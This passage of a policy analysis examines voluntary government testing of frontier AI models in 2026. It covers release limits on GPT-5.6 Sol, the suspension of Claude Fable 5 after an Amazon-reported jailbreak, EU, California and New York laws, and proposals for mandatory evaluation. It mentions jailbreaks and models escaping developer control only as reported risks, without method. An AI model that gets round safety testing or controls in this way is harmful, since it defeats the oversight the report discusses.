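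Delays and limits on release are much harder to trace to a government finding. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would at first be available only to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Officials were approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI accepted this limit at the government's request, but neither side published a test result that explained it, and OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. The episode is therefore weak evidence that testing influences launches, though it is good evidence that officials can.

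The suspension of Claude Fable 5 two weeks earlier began with a finding from Amazon. According to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, Amazon shared a report on the jailbreak with the administration, which worried about China's access to the model. Anthropic then had to restrict access, and it added a new filter before the model returned. Because Anthropic made these changes under an order, the case provides little evidence about what voluntary testing achieves.

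### Decisions companies made on their own tests

The best-known restriction on a model's release in 2026 came from the company's own assessment. In April, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for a general release. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. UK AISI's published tests supported Anthropic's account of the model's ability, but there is no public evidence that they prompted the decision.

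If anything, Anthropic influenced the government. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and got everyone worried. Sacks conceded there was "some truth to it", O'Brien reports. Officials grew more concerned about such models after Anthropic's warning, and Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June.

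The safeguards in Fable 5 were another choice Anthropic made on its own. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the system would send questions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic knew that its first biology filter was very broad, but launched with it because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

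| Case | Who found the problem | What happened | Could the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI | OpenAI fixed two vulnerabilities | Yes |
| GPT-5.6, before launch | UK AISI | OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | No published finding | OpenAI limited access to approved customers | In law, apparently |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon | Anthropic suspended the model and added a filter | No |
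| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic restricted the release | Its own decision |

In the public cases, voluntary government testing has led companies to fix problems, while restrictions on release came from a company's own judgment or from government pressure. There may be private cases that would change this conclusion.

### What a voluntary system cannot do

A tester without legal powers can lose access at any time, as UK AISI found in September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British did. The stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*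 (2026). Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI. The White House dropped its request in October, but it could make another.

Companies also shape the tests they agree to. They hold the data, logs and models that evaluators need. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that this lets them largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns. A government institute depends less on the developer than a private one does, because taxpayers fund it and the developer isn't its customer, but it still needs the developer to provide the model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues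 (2026) warn that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their tests less rigorous.

A voluntary tester also cannot block a release. When the government wanted to stop Fable 5, it had to use export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreigners. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched the models off for everyone.

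The government used a power designed for another purpose, which left its reasons unclear. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who also works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models did not already pose. Perhaps officials knew something he did not. A statute could have required them to state their grounds and given Anthropic a way to contest those grounds. Anthropic asked for roughly this at the time, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

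Governments can't test models from developers that have not signed a testing agreement, including every Chinese developer, until those models are released. If the model is open-weight, a worrying result may then help defenders prepare, but no one can recall the copies already downloaded.

### Do the reasons for keeping it voluntary hold up?

AI models can improve faster than legislation can keep up, which is a good reason to keep tests flexible but a weak argument against requiring companies to submit models for testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Amodei complaining that policy, "and especially legislation", moves very slowly. If a law had named ExploitBench as the official cyber test in July 2026, it would have been out of date by September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Congress could instead require testing and let an agency choose the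 tests and replace them as models improve.

Supporters also argue that companies share more with testers they trust, and there is evidence for this. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had given the American and British institutes both early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. This meant the institutes weren't limited to testing a version that the public would never use. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI could also read the reasoning of the model that monitors users' conversations. A company facing penalties might have shared only what the law specified.

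However, the trust that won UK AISI this access did not prevent a request from Washington from interrupting it in September. Companies also have plenty of discretion over testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, says its members carry out outside assessment "where appropriate". If companies decide when a test is appropriate, they may skip the ones most likely to embarrass them.

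The Trump administration's main stated reason for keeping testing voluntary is to avoid a licensing burden. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists reducing burdensome regulation among the June order's stated goals. In the same month, officials took one developer's models off the market and approved another's customers individually. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, objected that there was "No law. No process. No oversight." Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that by August other lawmakers were criticising the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy.

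A licence would at least come with published conditions and a deadline. The companies that dealt with officials in June had neither, so under the voluntary system they avoided the paperwork of licensing but still faced some of its drawbacks. But a badly run licensing office could delay harmless models for months, and small developers would be least able to survive the wait. A narrower law could avoid this by requiring companies to submit to testing and answer serious findings in writing, without requiring permission to launch. The Belfer Center's researchers recommend formal procedures of this kind for access, responses, repairs and follow-up checks, modelled on oversight in industries such as drugs, energy and transport.

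### What binding laws already require

Several laws already impose duties on the same companies for some of the same risks. The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including by trying to attack them, and to reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, whether or not it has signed a voluntary agreement.

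The Act doesn't require outside testing. A separate Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, does call for independent external evaluators. A developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The Code covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Evaluators' access is a weak point in the Code, as it is in voluntary testing. The Code calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it never specifies what that means in practice.

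The European Commission also has powers that CAISI lacks. It can evaluate a model itself, demand access to it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. These enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how the Commission will use them.

A binding duty can still fail if companies disagree about what it covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses two incidents involving OpenAI in 2026. One concerned RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, and the other was a breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the first to the EU's AI Office and has not said whether it reported the second. Legal uncertainty about the reporting duty may be partly to blame. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage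 to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a break-in that exposes data may not clearly qualify.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A company with annual revenue above $500 million that trains models with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

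SB 53 covers some subjects that CAISI's mandate leaves out. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes models that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that escape their developer's control. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Tests timed to a model's release can miss those risks. However, the summaries report the companies' own assessments, and the law doesn't assign anyone to repeat the tests.

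As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, but it shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee large developers. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither state requires outside testing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the two laws require developers to test their models and to publish the results, a safety framework and system cards. It says a federal law should add independent evaluation.

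| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must assess severe risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer must publish a safety framework | No, but the Code requires one for regulators | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | To the EU's AI Office | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours |
| Outside testing | Not in the Act; in the Code, with exceptions | Not required; must disclose any | Not required |
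| Government can demand the model for testing | Yes | No | No |
| Government can order a model's withdrawal | Yes | No | No |

None of these laws gives CAISI or UK AISI a right to see a model before its release. But they make it harder for a company to say nothing about a danger it has found, and they apply even to companies that would rather not take part in voluntary testing.

### Proposals to strengthen the American system

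The most modest proposal would keep testing voluntary and change who does it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set the threshold for a covered frontier model and decide which models cross it. No outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres work mainly for the government, already have secure facilities, and don't depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

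Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access. This is an easy improvement because a hospital could find out whether it qualifies without anyone revealing a test task. The assessors are a less complete solution because they would be independent of AI companies but much less independent of the NSA, whose judgment they would check. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already funds several of them. The order also covers only cyber abilities, so better assessors would not improve biological or chemical testing.

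Anthropic wants Congress to make testing compulsory. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. According to The Decoder, the company's framework would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, and the government could block risky models. The framework addresses the main weaknesses of the voluntary system, but it would probably need many more qualified evaluators than exist.

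OpenAI had published its own proposal for federal rules eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the proposal gave much more detail on how federal law should override state law than on how to measure risks, define thresholds or set up assessors. That emphasis suits a company that dislikes having to follow several states' laws. Anthropic would have Congress override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

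In November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further and set out five principles for legislation:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded inside companies
- "speed limits" on AI that builds better AI
- control over the pace of the most advanced work

Under the speed limits, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. The government could also block risky training, so it could intervene well before a launch. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

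Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the company's arrangements will create meaningful oversight, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that such access produces useful results. Both concerns are reasonable as long as a company can choose its evaluators and end the arrangement. A law could set those terms, and that is a better argument for Amodei's plan than Anthropic's good conduct.

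The plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic (Terry, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). Sacks called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), which means that an industry has bent regulation to serve its own interests. The usual worry is that a rich company can afford auditors and lawyers that a start-up cannot, so strict rules protect the companies that are already ahead. Anthropic has an obvious interest here. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the company is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

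Sacks's charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Regular audits would burden small developers most, unless the law exempted them with a revenue threshold like California's. A waiting period before a company can use a much stronger model would mainly slow the company with the strongest model, which may well be Anthropic. Sacks's objection is therefore a good reason to examine the thresholds closely, but not to reject compulsory testing altogether. Karpf is also suspicious of Amodei, but concludes that the industry should not be trusted to police itself.

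Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to turn September's voluntary Accord into binding regulation. Since the Accord relies on companies' own controls and on auditors, making it binding would not by itself give CAISI access to any model.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact" (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain would promote it during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. China belongs to the G20, so the Compact could in principle cover developers that CAISI's agreements can't.

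Governments would still have to turn international principles into duties for companies. Burnham has indicated that such principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee called for in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Until Parliament passes such a bill, UK AISI will keep testing only the unreleased models that companies choose to share.
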